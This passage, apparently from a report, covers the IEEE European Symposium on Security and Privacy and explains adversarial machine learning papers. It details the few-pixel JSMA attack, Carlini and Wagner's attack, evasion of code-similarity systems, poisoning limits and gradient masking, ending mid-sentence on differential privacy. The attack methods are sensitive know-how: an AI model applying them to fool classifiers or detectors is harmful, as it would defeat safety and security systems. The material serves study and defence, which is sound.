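# The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy and its machine learning papers

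## The symposium, its programme and the basic terms

The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) is a yearly academic conference on computer security. Its sponsor is a technical community within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. Researchers present work on encryption, software flaws, network attacks and online privacy. Machine learning takes up a small share of the programme, but two of the symposium's papers, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016) and *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), have become standard references on how learning systems fail under attack. Nicolas Papernot is the first author of both.

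EuroS&P is an offshoot of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an American conference nicknamed "Oakland" that dates from 1980. In IEEE's *Call For Papers* for the first edition, the organisers called EuroS&P the "European sister conference" of the older event. IEEE held that edition in Saarbrücken, Germany, on 21–24 March 2016, with a keynote by the cryptographer Adi Shamir on attacks against internet-connected devices, and announced that the symposium would meet every year in a European city. The city usually changes, but Genoa and Vienna each appear twice in *European Symposium on Security and Privacy*, a page of the open computer science bibliography dblp. The pandemic is probably why Genoa hosted again in 2022, since IEEE (2020) had moved the September 2020 meeting there online.

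The steering committee, which oversees the whole series, began with six researchers. IEEE lists Michael Backes of Saarland University as chair, with Gilles Barthe (IMDEA Software Institute), Virgil Gligor (Carnegie Mellon University), Patrick McDaniel (Pennsylvania State University), Adrian Perrig (ETH Zurich) and Bart Preneel (KU Leuven). According to IEEE, the same six were still the members in 2026. McDaniel co-wrote both of the machine learning papers named above.

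### Selection of papers

A separate program committee reads the submissions. Authors submit anonymously, and reviewers with a personal or professional tie to an author must not take part in the decision. Under IEEE's *Call for Papers* for 2026, review ran in two rounds. The committee first rejected papers that had no chance of acceptance, then sent questions to the remaining authors and considered their replies before deciding. IEEE (2026) set the submission deadline at 20 November 2025 and the final notification at 5 March 2026.

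The symposium accepted 29 of 169 submissions (17%) for its first edition in 2016 and 38 of 194 (20%) for its second in 2017. These figures appear in *Submission Data for 2017 CORE conference Re-ranking process* (Murray, 2017), which cites the front matter of IEEE's own proceedings. Murray was applying for a higher rank from CORE, a body that ranks computing conferences, and conceded that such figures are a noisy signal of quality.

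From the start, the organisers have wanted a somewhat bolder programme than Oakland's. In 2016 they hoped to accept more "far-reaching" and "risky" papers, and in 2026 they still described EuroS&P as the "younger and more adventurous sibling". The programme has also grown too large for its rooms, and in 2026 every accepted paper got a poster and a short talk of perhaps five to ten minutes.

Papers whose titles begin with "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge", organize and assess existing work instead of reporting a new result. IEEE accepts such a paper if it offers an important new viewpoint on an established field, supports or challenges a long-held belief with compelling evidence, or sets out a convincing new classification. A plain survey does not qualify. The committee holds SoK papers to the same standard as other papers. One SoK paper from 2025 examines the security of contactless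 payment cards.

The main conference's committee does not review EuroS&P workshop papers, though citations often fail to distinguish them from main conference papers. Workshops are one-day meetings on narrower subjects, each with its own organisers and call for papers. IEEE's *Call For Workshop Proposals* for 2026 set deadlines of 12 March for workshop papers and 10 April for decisions, which left about four weeks for review, compared with fifteen for the main conference. Workshop papers normally appear in a separate volume that accompanies the main proceedings. Two of the nine workshops in IEEE's *Workshops* for 2026 dealt with AI, one with explainable AI and the other with measuring security in systems that contain AI.

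### The programme since 2016

Most EuroS&P papers have nothing to do with machine learning, and some of the best known are in cryptography. dblp's *EuroS&P 2016* lists the paper on Argon2, a function for storing passwords, a few entries before Papernot's paper. Argon2 is designed to need a lot of memory, which makes it expensive for a thief to test millions of guesses. A year later, Joël Alwen and Jeremiah Blocki presented steps towards a practical attack on one of its variants at the symposium. dblp's *EuroS&P 2018* lists the machine learning SoK in the same volume as CRYSTALS-Kyber, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST based its 2024 standard for this purpose on Kyber.

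The share of machine learning papers is small, but its exact size depends on which papers count. The table below counts each research or SoK paper in the main proceedings once and leaves out keynotes and workshop papers. A paper is "about learning systems" if its title shows that it attacks, defends or tests a system that learns from data. That column excludes papers that only use learning as a tool, such as DeepRefiner (2018), which uses neural networks to detect malicious Android apps. It also excludes cryptographic methods for training or running a model on secret data, such as EzPC (2019), although a looser rule would include them.

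Two papers in the table come up again later in the report. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to detect that a customer is copying a model through its answers. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues) presented inputs designed to make a model waste energy and time. For the years without a count, rankdblp, a website built on dblp's records, lists a 2020 comparison of methods for explaining the decisions of deep learning in security, a 2021 study of whether an attacker can work out a person's private attributes from a model, and a 2024 technique for telling whether a given record was in the training data.

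| Year | City | Papers | About learning systems | Main machine learning papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Saarbrücken | 29 | 1 | Papernot and colleagues on forcing a label by changing a few pixels |
| 2017 | Paris | 38 | 1 | FairTest, a tool that looks for unfair associations in data-driven applications |
| 2018 | London | 33 | 2 | Papernot and colleagues' SoK; a comparison of attacks on learning with attacks on digital watermarks |
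| 2019 | Stockholm | 41 | 2 | Juuti and colleagues on model theft; the limits of coarser pixel values as a defence |
| 2020 | Genoa (online) | not counted | not counted | Comparison of explanation methods |
| 2021 | Vienna | not counted | not counted | Shumailov and colleagues on energy; inference of private attributes |
| 2022 | Genoa | 42 | 7 | Backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in training); physical attacks on computer vision; model theft; removal of training data |
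| 2023 | Delft | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| 2024 | Vienna | not counted | not counted | Detection of training records |
| 2025 | Venice | 60 | 5 | Removal of training data; robustness of code-matching systems; deepfake detectors |
| 2026 | Lisbon | 82 | about 12 | Sabotage of shared training; leaks after data removal; limits of watermarks |

The totals may be off by a paper or so. For 2017 the table uses Murray's count of 38, but dblp's *EuroS&P 2017* has 39 entries. dblp's *EuroS&P 2019* has 41, and a gap in the page numbers has room for only one more paper. The 2022 figure of 42 comes from an IEEE list sorted by topic, after removing repeats, because many titles appear under several headings. The counts in the column on learning systems are less certain still, because they are based on titles alone. Three further papers from 2022 are borderline, including one on an audio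 test for telling humans from bots that relies on fooling speech recognition.

Even so, the direction is fairly clear. One or two papers a year dealt with the security of learning systems up to 2019, out of thirty or forty. By 2022 the number was seven, or one in six, and the 2026 share is close to that. The year between them was leaner. In the 2025 contents published by IEEE (2025), five of 60 papers meet the rule:

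- an attack that infers private attributes of participants in federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their data
- a benchmark of methods for removing training data from image classifiers
- a watermark with which participants in federated learning can mark a model
- a test of systems that match similar pieces of compiled code
- an SoK that benchmarks deepfake detectors

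No title from 2025 or 2026 refers to an attack on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, though a paper may contain an attack that isn't reflected in its title. Language models appear mostly as tools. One 2025 paper uses them to turn reports on cyber threats into structured data, and another uses them to imitate industrial equipment as bait for intruders. On the 2026 list from IEEE, one paper presents a defence that steers language models towards writing safer code, and another studies how robust the watermarks of generative models can be.

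Research on such attacks also has a specialised venue, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). According to *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the fourth SaTML was held at the Technical University of Munich on 23–25 March 2026. Its topics included attacks, defences, privacy, fairness and interpretability.

### Basic terms

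A toy spam filter is enough to explain most of the vocabulary in these papers. The filter counts how often the word "free" occurs in a message (*f*) and how often the word "meeting" occurs (*m*), and computes

score = 3*f* − 2*m* − 1.

If the score is above zero, the message goes to the spam folder. The filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its classes are spam and not spam. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten classes, and its inputs are pixel brightness values instead of word counts.

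The numbers 3, −2 and −1 came from training, in which a program goes through many messages that people have already sorted and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the filter gets one wrong. After that the numbers stay fixed, and applying them to a new message is called inference. A message with two instances of "free" and one of "meeting" scores 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the filter marks it as spam. Security researchers also use "inference" for an attacker's deductions, as in the attribute inference papers above.

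The gradient is the list of slopes of the score, one for each input. Each slope gives the change in the score for a small increase in that input while the others stay the same. For the spam filter the gradient is (3, −2), so one more "free" raises the score by 3 and one more "meeting" lowers it by 2. These slopes are the same for every message because the formula is a weighted sum. A neural network has many layers of such sums with a nonlinear function after each, so its slopes change as the input values change. A gradient computed for one picture therefore reliably predicts only the effect of small changes to that picture.

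In training, the program calculates how the filter's error changes with its internal numbers and adjusts them, while the inputs stay fixed. An attacker can use the same calculus to adjust the input instead, while those numbers stay fixed.

Suppose a spammer wants the message above to get through. Adding the word "meeting" once lowers the score to 1, which still counts as spam. Adding it twice lowers the score to 6 − 6 − 1 = −1, and the filter lets the message pass, although any human reader would still see an advertisement. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to make a trained model get it wrong. Papernot and colleagues called this an "adversarial sample" in 2016.

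The difficulty of the attack depends on the spammer's access to the model. With white-box access, the spammer knows the model's internals, in this case the formula, and can calculate that two extra words will be enough. With black-box access, the spammer can only send messages and see how the filter classifies them. Trial and error would get past this filter in a few attempts, but it is harder with pictures, which have thousands of pixels and where most changes don't help the attacker. Some services make the search easier by returning a probability for each class instead of only the most likely label.

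A paying customer normally has black-box access to a model. In an example from Juuti and colleagues, a client sends a photograph of a road sign to an online prediction service and gets back the answer "speed limit 80 km/h" without seeing the model. The client can still collect many such answers and use them to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. Because the client can see the surrogate's internals, they can compute its gradients, build adversarial examples and try them on the service. These examples often work on both models, which researchers call transferability.

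## Forcing a chosen label by changing a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, showed how an attacker can make a neural network give an image almost any label by changing a few of its pixels. They posted the paper online in November 2015, four months before presenting it at the first EuroS&P. Their attack, usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes only a few selected pixels, but by as much as possible, whereas the earlier fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a small amount.

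JSMA is designed to keep the L0 distance small, which is the number of input features that differ between the original and the altered input, however large each difference is. In a greyscale image, changing one pixel gives an L0 distance of 1, whether the pixel goes from black to white or changes by a barely visible shade. A pixel in a colour image has three colour values, and JSMA counts each as a separate feature.

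### Attacker goals and knowledge

Papernot and colleagues sort attackers by goal and by knowledge. The easiest of their four goals is confidence reduction, which only lowers the network's confidence in its answer. In misclassification, the attacker causes any wrong label. In targeted misclassification, the attacker produces an input that gets a chosen label, even if a person would see nothing recognizable in it. Source/target misclassification is the hardest, because the attacker has to start from a particular input, such as a picture of a 3, and get a chosen label for it, such as 8.

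The five levels of knowledge, from strongest to weakest, are:

- the training data and the full network, including its weights
- the full network without the training data
- a data set similar to the training data, without the network
- black-box access to the network, which the authors call an "oracle"
- a collection of inputs and outputs that the attacker did not choose

JSMA is used for source/target misclassification. It is a white-box attack because it requires the full network, though not the training data. The paper covers only attacks on a trained network, not tampering with its training.

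### How the attack works

Let F be the function that the network computes, X the original image, δ the change to it and Y* the output that the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y*,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, in this case the number of changed pixels. Finding the true minimum is hard for a deep network because F is nonlinear and non-convex. JSMA instead builds up the change step by step:

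1. Compute the forward derivative of the network at the current image.
2. Use it to score every pair of pixels still in the search.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the pixel budget has run out or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack never undoes a change, so a bad early choice stays in the image.

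The forward derivative is the matrix of slopes ∂F_j/∂x_i, one for each output j and each input i. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,840 slopes. The attacker computes them layer by layer with the chain rule. For each neuron, the attacker multiplies the weighted sum of the previous layer's slopes by the slope of the neuron's activation function.

The paper illustrates why these slopes are useful with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It was trained to compute logical AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Fractional inputs count as the nearest whole number, so (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both count as (1, 0), and the right answer for both is 0. The network's output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) but 0.95 at (1, 0.43), which rounds to the wrong answer, 1. The average slope over that step of 0.06 is 0.84 / 0.06 = 14, while near (1, 0) the slope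 is close to zero and the same step would barely change the output. In effect, the network's boundary lies near 0.4 instead of 0.5, and inputs between the two boundaries get the wrong answer.

With several classes, the attacker needs a score that combines the slopes. For a target class t and a pixel i, let

α_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i, the slope of the target's output, and

β_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i, the sum of the slopes of all other outputs.

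The saliency map gives each pixel the score

S(X, t)[i] = α_i × |β_i| if α_i ≥ 0 and β_i ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A pixel therefore gets a positive score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack scores pairs of pixels. It adds the two pixels' α values, does the same for their β values, and picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those whose sums satisfy α > 0 and β < 0.

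Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first pixel fails alone because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it lowers the target. Added together, their values are α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

The attack uses the slopes of the ten neurons just before the step that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, because that step produces extreme slopes. It would also make the condition on β pointless, since probabilities add up to 1 and any gain for the target is a loss for the rest.

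In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that raw scores cause a different problem. If changing a pixel raises the target's score by 10 but also raises the least likely class's score by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class may have no chance of being predicted.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, each with 784 greyscale pixels (28 × 28). Their network, a version of LeNet, an early digit recognizer, labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly. They first attacked one image of each digit, with no limit on the number of changes, and succeeded for all 90 combinations of original and target digit.

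The main test used 30,000 images and tried to make the network label each one as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of an image's 784 pixels, which allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Each altered image took less than a second to produce. The success rate was 97.05% for both the network's training images and the test images, so the attack does not depend on the network having seen the image before.

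Lowering pixel brightness worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. It can only erase parts of a digit, and the authors suggested that this leaves the network with too little information to recognise the target.

As a simple defence, they also added 18,000 adversarial samples to the training data, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2%, to about nine in ten, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%, from 32 to about 43. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reports a similar test with 20,000 added images, made with JSMA or one of two refined versions of it. The retrained networks were harder to attack and slightly less accurate. One of the refined versions remained the most efficient attack whichever images were added.

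### Hardness and adversarial distance

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to get labelled as other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As target labels, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were hard. This is probably because the attack only adds bright pixels, and filling in a 1 is easier than hiding most of an 8.

Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source class s into target class t as

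H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels that the attacker changes at that success rate. They estimated this area under the curve by running the attack with nine different caps, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. A defender could use the result to find the classes most at risk, but only after carrying out thousands of attacks.

The adversarial distance is an attempt to predict the difficulty in advance, for a single image:

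A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive saliency score) / (total number of features).

If 196 of 784 pixels have a positive score at the start, the distance is 0.75. A value near 1 means that few pixels help the attacker. In the experiments, the authors counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. They proposed measuring the whole network's robustness by the smallest distance over a large set of images and targets.

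The evidence for this measure is thin. The paper averages the distance for each pair of classes, using 1,000 samples and one network, and reports that the resulting grid resembles the hardness grid, but it gives no correlation. The formula ignores how strongly each pixel helps and how the slopes change during the attack. It also comes from JSMA's own score, so at best it predicts how well JSMA will do, and another attack may find an easy change that JSMA misses. A network whose slopes round to zero can get the maximum distance of 1 for every image while still making the same mistakes. The next section covers this problem, which is called gradient masking.

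A guarantee would require proving that no change of up to k pixels alters the label. This is difficult because the images that differ from the original in at most k pixels do not form a convex set, which fast verification methods usually need. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the smallest convex set that contains all these images and a way to compute tight bounds over it. This made the best existing verifier for few-pixel changes between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

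### Visibility of the changes

A change to only a few pixels can still be visible. Papernot and colleagues wrote that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", based on a study with 349 participants on the online work platform Mechanical Turk. The participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of the altered images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more pixels changed.

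This shows that people can still read most of the altered digits, as the attack requires, but not whether they noticed the changes, because nobody asked them. A person can read a 3 covered in white specks and still see the specks. In the paper's own tests, a simple statistic, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, was always higher for adversarial samples than for normal images. Carlini and Wagner described the changes from their own few-pixel attack as "visually noticeable", although it changes fewer pixels than JSMA.

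Smaller changes to each pixel are harder to see, but the attacker has to alter more pixels. When the attack changed pixel values by at most 0.7 of the full range, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that controls both how much each pixel changes and how many pixels change.

Detectors can also look for large changes to isolated pixels. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested such a detector against two attacks, one of them JSMA, which was by then available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library. In *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector caught essentially all examples from Sparse-PGD, a recent few-pixel attack, when 10 to 100 pixels had changed. However, Sparse-PGD doesn't try to avoid detection, and an attacker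 who knew about the detector might evade it more often.

### Larger images

Papernot and colleagues saw "no reason to believe that our method will not perform well" on larger networks, but the size of the input turned out to be an obstacle. JSMA examines every pair of features in every round, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST image has a manageable 306,936 pairs (784 × 783 / 2).

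In a 2017 Oakland paper, Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their new L0 attack on MNIST and two colour photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They estimated that JSMA would need 2^36 operations per round on ImageNet, roughly two for each pair, which was too many for them to run. Its success rate dropped sharply without the search over pairs, so they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

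Carlini and Wagner's own attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then reduces that number, whereas JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them. Their attack finds an adversarial example with small changes spread over the image, identifies the pixel that contributes least to the result, and permanently fixes it at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until it can no longer find an adversarial example. It can also use intermediate brightness values.

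The table gives the average number of changed pixels for a randomly chosen target label. The JSMA column is for the version that uses raw scores, as in the original paper.

| Images | Input values | Pairs per round | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 306,936 | 56 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 4.7 million | 58 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | about 36 billion | failed | 410 |

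Both attacks always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in this test, but JSMA changed about four times as many pixels. JSMA's MNIST figure is higher than the 32 pixels in the original paper, at least partly because Carlini and Wagner set no cap on changed pixels, so difficult images raised the average instead of counting as failures. On ImageNet, 410 pixels are less than 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels on MNIST. The newer attack took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised version of JSMA.

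The two attacks also give different results on a blank image. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to add pixels to an empty picture until the network classified it as each digit in turn, and a person could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. They took this as evidence that the saliency map finds the features that matter for a class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their attack, none of the digits was recognisable, so the network evidently needs much less than the shape of a digit to assign a label.

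### Malware and compiled code

Papernot and colleagues expected attacks that change only a few features to be particularly useful against malware detectors, though they did not test this. A program is harder to alter than an image, so an attacker would benefit from having to change less of it.

In *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (EuroS&P 2025), Capozzi, Tang and colleagues attacked systems that compare functions, the small units that make up a program, after a compiler has turned them into machine code. Analysts use these systems to find known malware routines or known security holes in software whose source code they don't have. Given a function, such a system ranks a pool of stored functions by their similarity to it.

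Capozzi and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who sees only the similarity scores. They changed functions in four ways that preserve what the code does: reordering independent instructions, splitting a block of code with jumps, adding a branch that never runs, and inserting instructions whose effects the code then reverses. The attack runs for up to 30 rounds, trying many such edits in each round and usually keeping the one that improves the score most. Like JSMA, it is a greedy search, but it doesn't use gradients.

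They tested eight models on functions from eight open-source projects, with 1,000 queries for each type of attack. Each function had four variants, from two compilers and two optimisation settings. The untargeted attack was meant to push all variants of a function out of the ten most similar results, for example to hide a known security hole. The targeted attack was meant to bring the variants of a different, chosen function into the top ten, for example to make malicious code look harmless. With partial credit for moving some of the four variants, the average success rates in a pool of 128 functions were 95.81% for untargeted attacks and 57.06% for targeted ones. In a pool of 512, the targeted rate fell to 33.76%, because more functions could fill the top ten places.

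These attacks changed a great deal of code. The original functions had about 100 instructions on average, and successful attacks added about 250 in the untargeted case and about 150 in the targeted case. Capozzi and colleagues argued that the amount of change matters little here as long as the code looks plausible to an analyst. When they penalised added instructions, in a test on three of the models, success fell steeply:

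| Penalty on added code | Untargeted success | Instructions added | Targeted success | Instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.76% | 206 | 52.77% | 145 |
| Weak | 77.39% | 32 | 27.74% | 19 |
| Strong | 24.59% | 20 | 9.94% | 6 |

The targeted rate under the strong penalty is barely higher than the 8% or so that random edits achieved on the same three models. Learned models of code are easy to fool, as one would expect from the 2016 paper, but small changes are much less effective than they are on images. The comparison is limited because these systems match functions and don't classify whole programs as malware. The researchers also edited a structured representation of the code instead of the finished program files, though they argue that an attacker could make the same edits before assembling the program.

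### Few-pixel attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

JSMA is now mainly of historical interest as an attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists it among the first few-pixel methods and compares a new attack with others much stronger than JSMA, such as Sparse-PGD and a random search called Sparse-RS. The paper also measures a basic weakness of methods like JSMA, which rely on slopes to predict the effect of large changes. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was 0.10 to 0.28, and on ImageNet it was around zero.

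The new attack still uses slopes to suggest pixels, but it keeps a change only if the change moves the image closer to a wrong label, a check that JSMA lacks. Removing this check raised the new attack's failure rate by 9 to 29 percentage points. The table shows how many images the models still classified correctly under the full attack. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than forcing a chosen one.

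| Images | Training of the model | Pixels changed | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | against small changes spread over the image (nine models) | 20 | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | against few-pixel attacks (two models) | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | ordinary | 50 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | against small changes spread over the image (four models) | 50 | 4.0–26.4% |

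Training against few-pixel attacks helps, but even the best of these models misclassified 42% of the images when an attacker could change 2% of the pixels. Under the Sparse-PGD attack, it classified at least 80% of the images correctly. It had been trained with Sparse-PGD, so that test overstated its robustness to other attacks.

Such training is also difficult, which *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) attributes to the size of the allowed changes. When a few pixels can take any value, two permitted versions of an image can lie far apart, and the error that training must reduce varies more abruptly between them than when every pixel changes only slightly. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found, across several data sets and network designs, that when adversarial training works, it usually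 forces the attacker to change more features. Papernot and colleagues had seen the same effect on MNIST in their retraining test.

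## A threat model for machine learning systems

An attacker can fool a trained classifier, tamper with its training data, copy the model or find out whose records it was trained on. In their 2018 SoK, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues brought these attacks into a single threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It covers the whole system, from the sensor to the final action, whereas earlier classifications dealt mainly with the learning algorithm. The paper does not cover the effects of AI on the safety of society, for which it refers readers to a review by Amodei and colleagues.

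### From a traffic sign to the brakes

One of the paper's examples is a car that recognises traffic signs. The table follows a stop sign through the system, with one possible attack at each stage.

| Stage | Form of the sign | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Painted metal | Put stickers on the sign |
| Camera | Image file | Replace the file |
| Pre-processing | Array of numbers between 0 and 1 | Change individual numbers |
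| Model | Probability for each type of sign | Change the model's weights |
| Brakes | Command to stop | Block the command |

JSMA, the few-pixel attack from 2016, sets pixel values directly, so it needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. An attacker at the roadside needs a change that survives the camera and the pre-processing. Such changes usually have to be larger, but they are still feasible. Papernot and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues photographed printouts of adversarial images, and an object recognition model still misclassified them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes a more recent example in which researchers fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers.

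Attackers can also tamper with the training data, especially if the system keeps learning after its release. This is called poisoning. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that flags network traffic lying too far from the average of recent traffic. An attacker can add well-chosen traffic to slowly move that average until an attack looks normal. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours.

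### Trust and capabilities

The trust model lists the people involved in a system and how far each can be trusted. For a face recognition login, Papernot and colleagues distinguish the organisation that deploys it (the data owner), the vendor that built it (the system provider), the employees who log in (the consumers) and outsiders who may be able to influence its inputs. Each may be trusted, untrusted or trusted only for certain actions. The right assignment depends on the deployment, so Papernot and colleagues do not recommend a particular one.

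They rank an attacker's capabilities during training from weakest to strongest:

- reading some or all of the training data, which can be enough to build a substitute model
- injection, or adding new examples
- modification, or changing existing examples
- logic corruption, or changing the learning algorithm itself

At inference, the attacker can no longer change the model, so the threat depends on what the attacker knows. The SoK uses "white-box" broadly, for any attacker who knows something about the model's design, its weights or its training data. White-box access is plausible, since companies install compressed models on phones, where an attacker can reverse-engineer them.

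### The four properties

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The SoK adds privacy:

- **Integrity** fails when an attacker controls what the model outputs, for instance when a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit.
- **Availability** fails when legitimate users can't get useful or timely results, for instance when false stop signs keep a car from moving.
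- **Confidentiality** fails when the model's design, its weights or its data reach someone who should not have them.
- **Privacy** fails when the model reveals something about the people in its data, such as whether a patient's record was used in training.

Integrity and availability overlap because the same methods can damage both. Poisoning may cause one chosen error or make a model useless for everyone.

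Papernot and colleagues argue that confidentiality and privacy differ in who is trusted. A financial firm that does not trust its customers wants to keep its trading model confidential. Patients who do not trust a clinic want to keep their data confidential from it, and if they distrust the model's other users, they want privacy from those users. In each case, someone tries to learn about a model or its data through access they already have.

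This works well for describing attacks but less well for choosing a defence. Differential privacy, explained below, limits what a model reveals about its training records, but as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it gives no guarantee against copying the model. A defender therefore needs to know what is at risk as well as whom to distrust.

### The limits of learning from poisoned data

The SoK's main theoretical result on poisoning is from 1993. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an attacker who controls each training example with probability β. They proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε in all cases unless

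β < ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1% of the data.

The number can be derived from the example of a spam filter. Suppose that messages about pills are always spam, and that either messages about prizes or messages about invoices are spam, but not both. The filter's developer has 110 training messages labelled as spam: 90 about pills, 10 about prizes and 10 about invoices. An attacker planted whichever of the last two groups isn't really spam. The data are identical in both cases, and the attacker can balance the messages labelled as legitimate in the same way. The filter can therefore do no better than a guess, and a wrong guess misses 10 of the 100 genuine spam messages. The attacker needed to plant 10 of the 110 messages, or 9.1%.

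More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* confirms that the limit holds for any sample size. The limit is only an upper bound, and tampering with 5% of the data may already push the error above 10%. Kearns and Li's guarantee requires β to be below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example, and even then finding a good rule may take an impractical amount of computation. But their proof assumes the worst possible data, so a particular system may tolerate more.

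Random errors do much less harm than malicious ones. When labels are flipped at random, many algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy at any error rate clearly below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). The SoK also includes an experiment in which Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, but only about 30% when they chose examples that the model classified with confidence.

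### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

Attacks such as JSMA follow a model's slopes to find a change to the input that causes a wrong prediction. A defence called gradient masking trains the model so that its slopes are close to zero around normal inputs, which leaves the attacker without a direction to follow. But the model still makes wrong predictions on inputs a little further away, and the attacker can find them with a surrogate, which the SoK calls a substitute model. The substitute imitates the defended model's answers but still has usable slopes, so adversarial examples built on it often fool the defended model too.

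Papernot and colleagues suggest two reasons why such examples transfer between models. The regions where a model makes mistakes extend in many directions, so these regions are likely to overlap between two models. Two models that perform equally well on the same task also probably have similar boundaries between classes. In the group's earlier tests on commercial platforms, examples made using a substitute model fooled a network hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time and a simpler model hosted by Amazon 96% of the time.

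Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had themselves proposed at Oakland in 2016, is the best-known case. A first network labels the training images with probabilities, such as 90% for a 3 and 8% for an 8. A second network learns from these instead of the plain label "3", which makes its output change more smoothly as the image changes. This seemed to help at first, because JSMA and the fast gradient sign method needed larger changes to fool the second network. Carlini and Wagner then found a white-box attack that distillation did not stop, and the substitute method also fooled distilled networks.

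The SoK concludes that an attacker can evade "any defense" that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. Later work mostly supports this claim, although it was a strong one to base on a few defences, as adversarial examples sometimes fail to transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that defeated several such defences by approximating hidden slopes, and a study by Tramèr and colleagues that circumvented 13 defences against adversarial examples.

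Adversarial training, the retraining that Papernot and colleagues tested in 2016, is meant to correct the model's predictions. In one MNIST test it reduced the error rate on examples from the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model was no longer robust when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked it with a method not used in training. NIST's taxonomy still lists adversarial training among the three most promising defences. The others are randomized smoothing, which bases a prediction on many noisy copies of the input, and formal verification, which proves that no change of a given size alters the label.

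### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a single person's record can affect the result of a computation. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ) differentially private if, for any two data sets T and T′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

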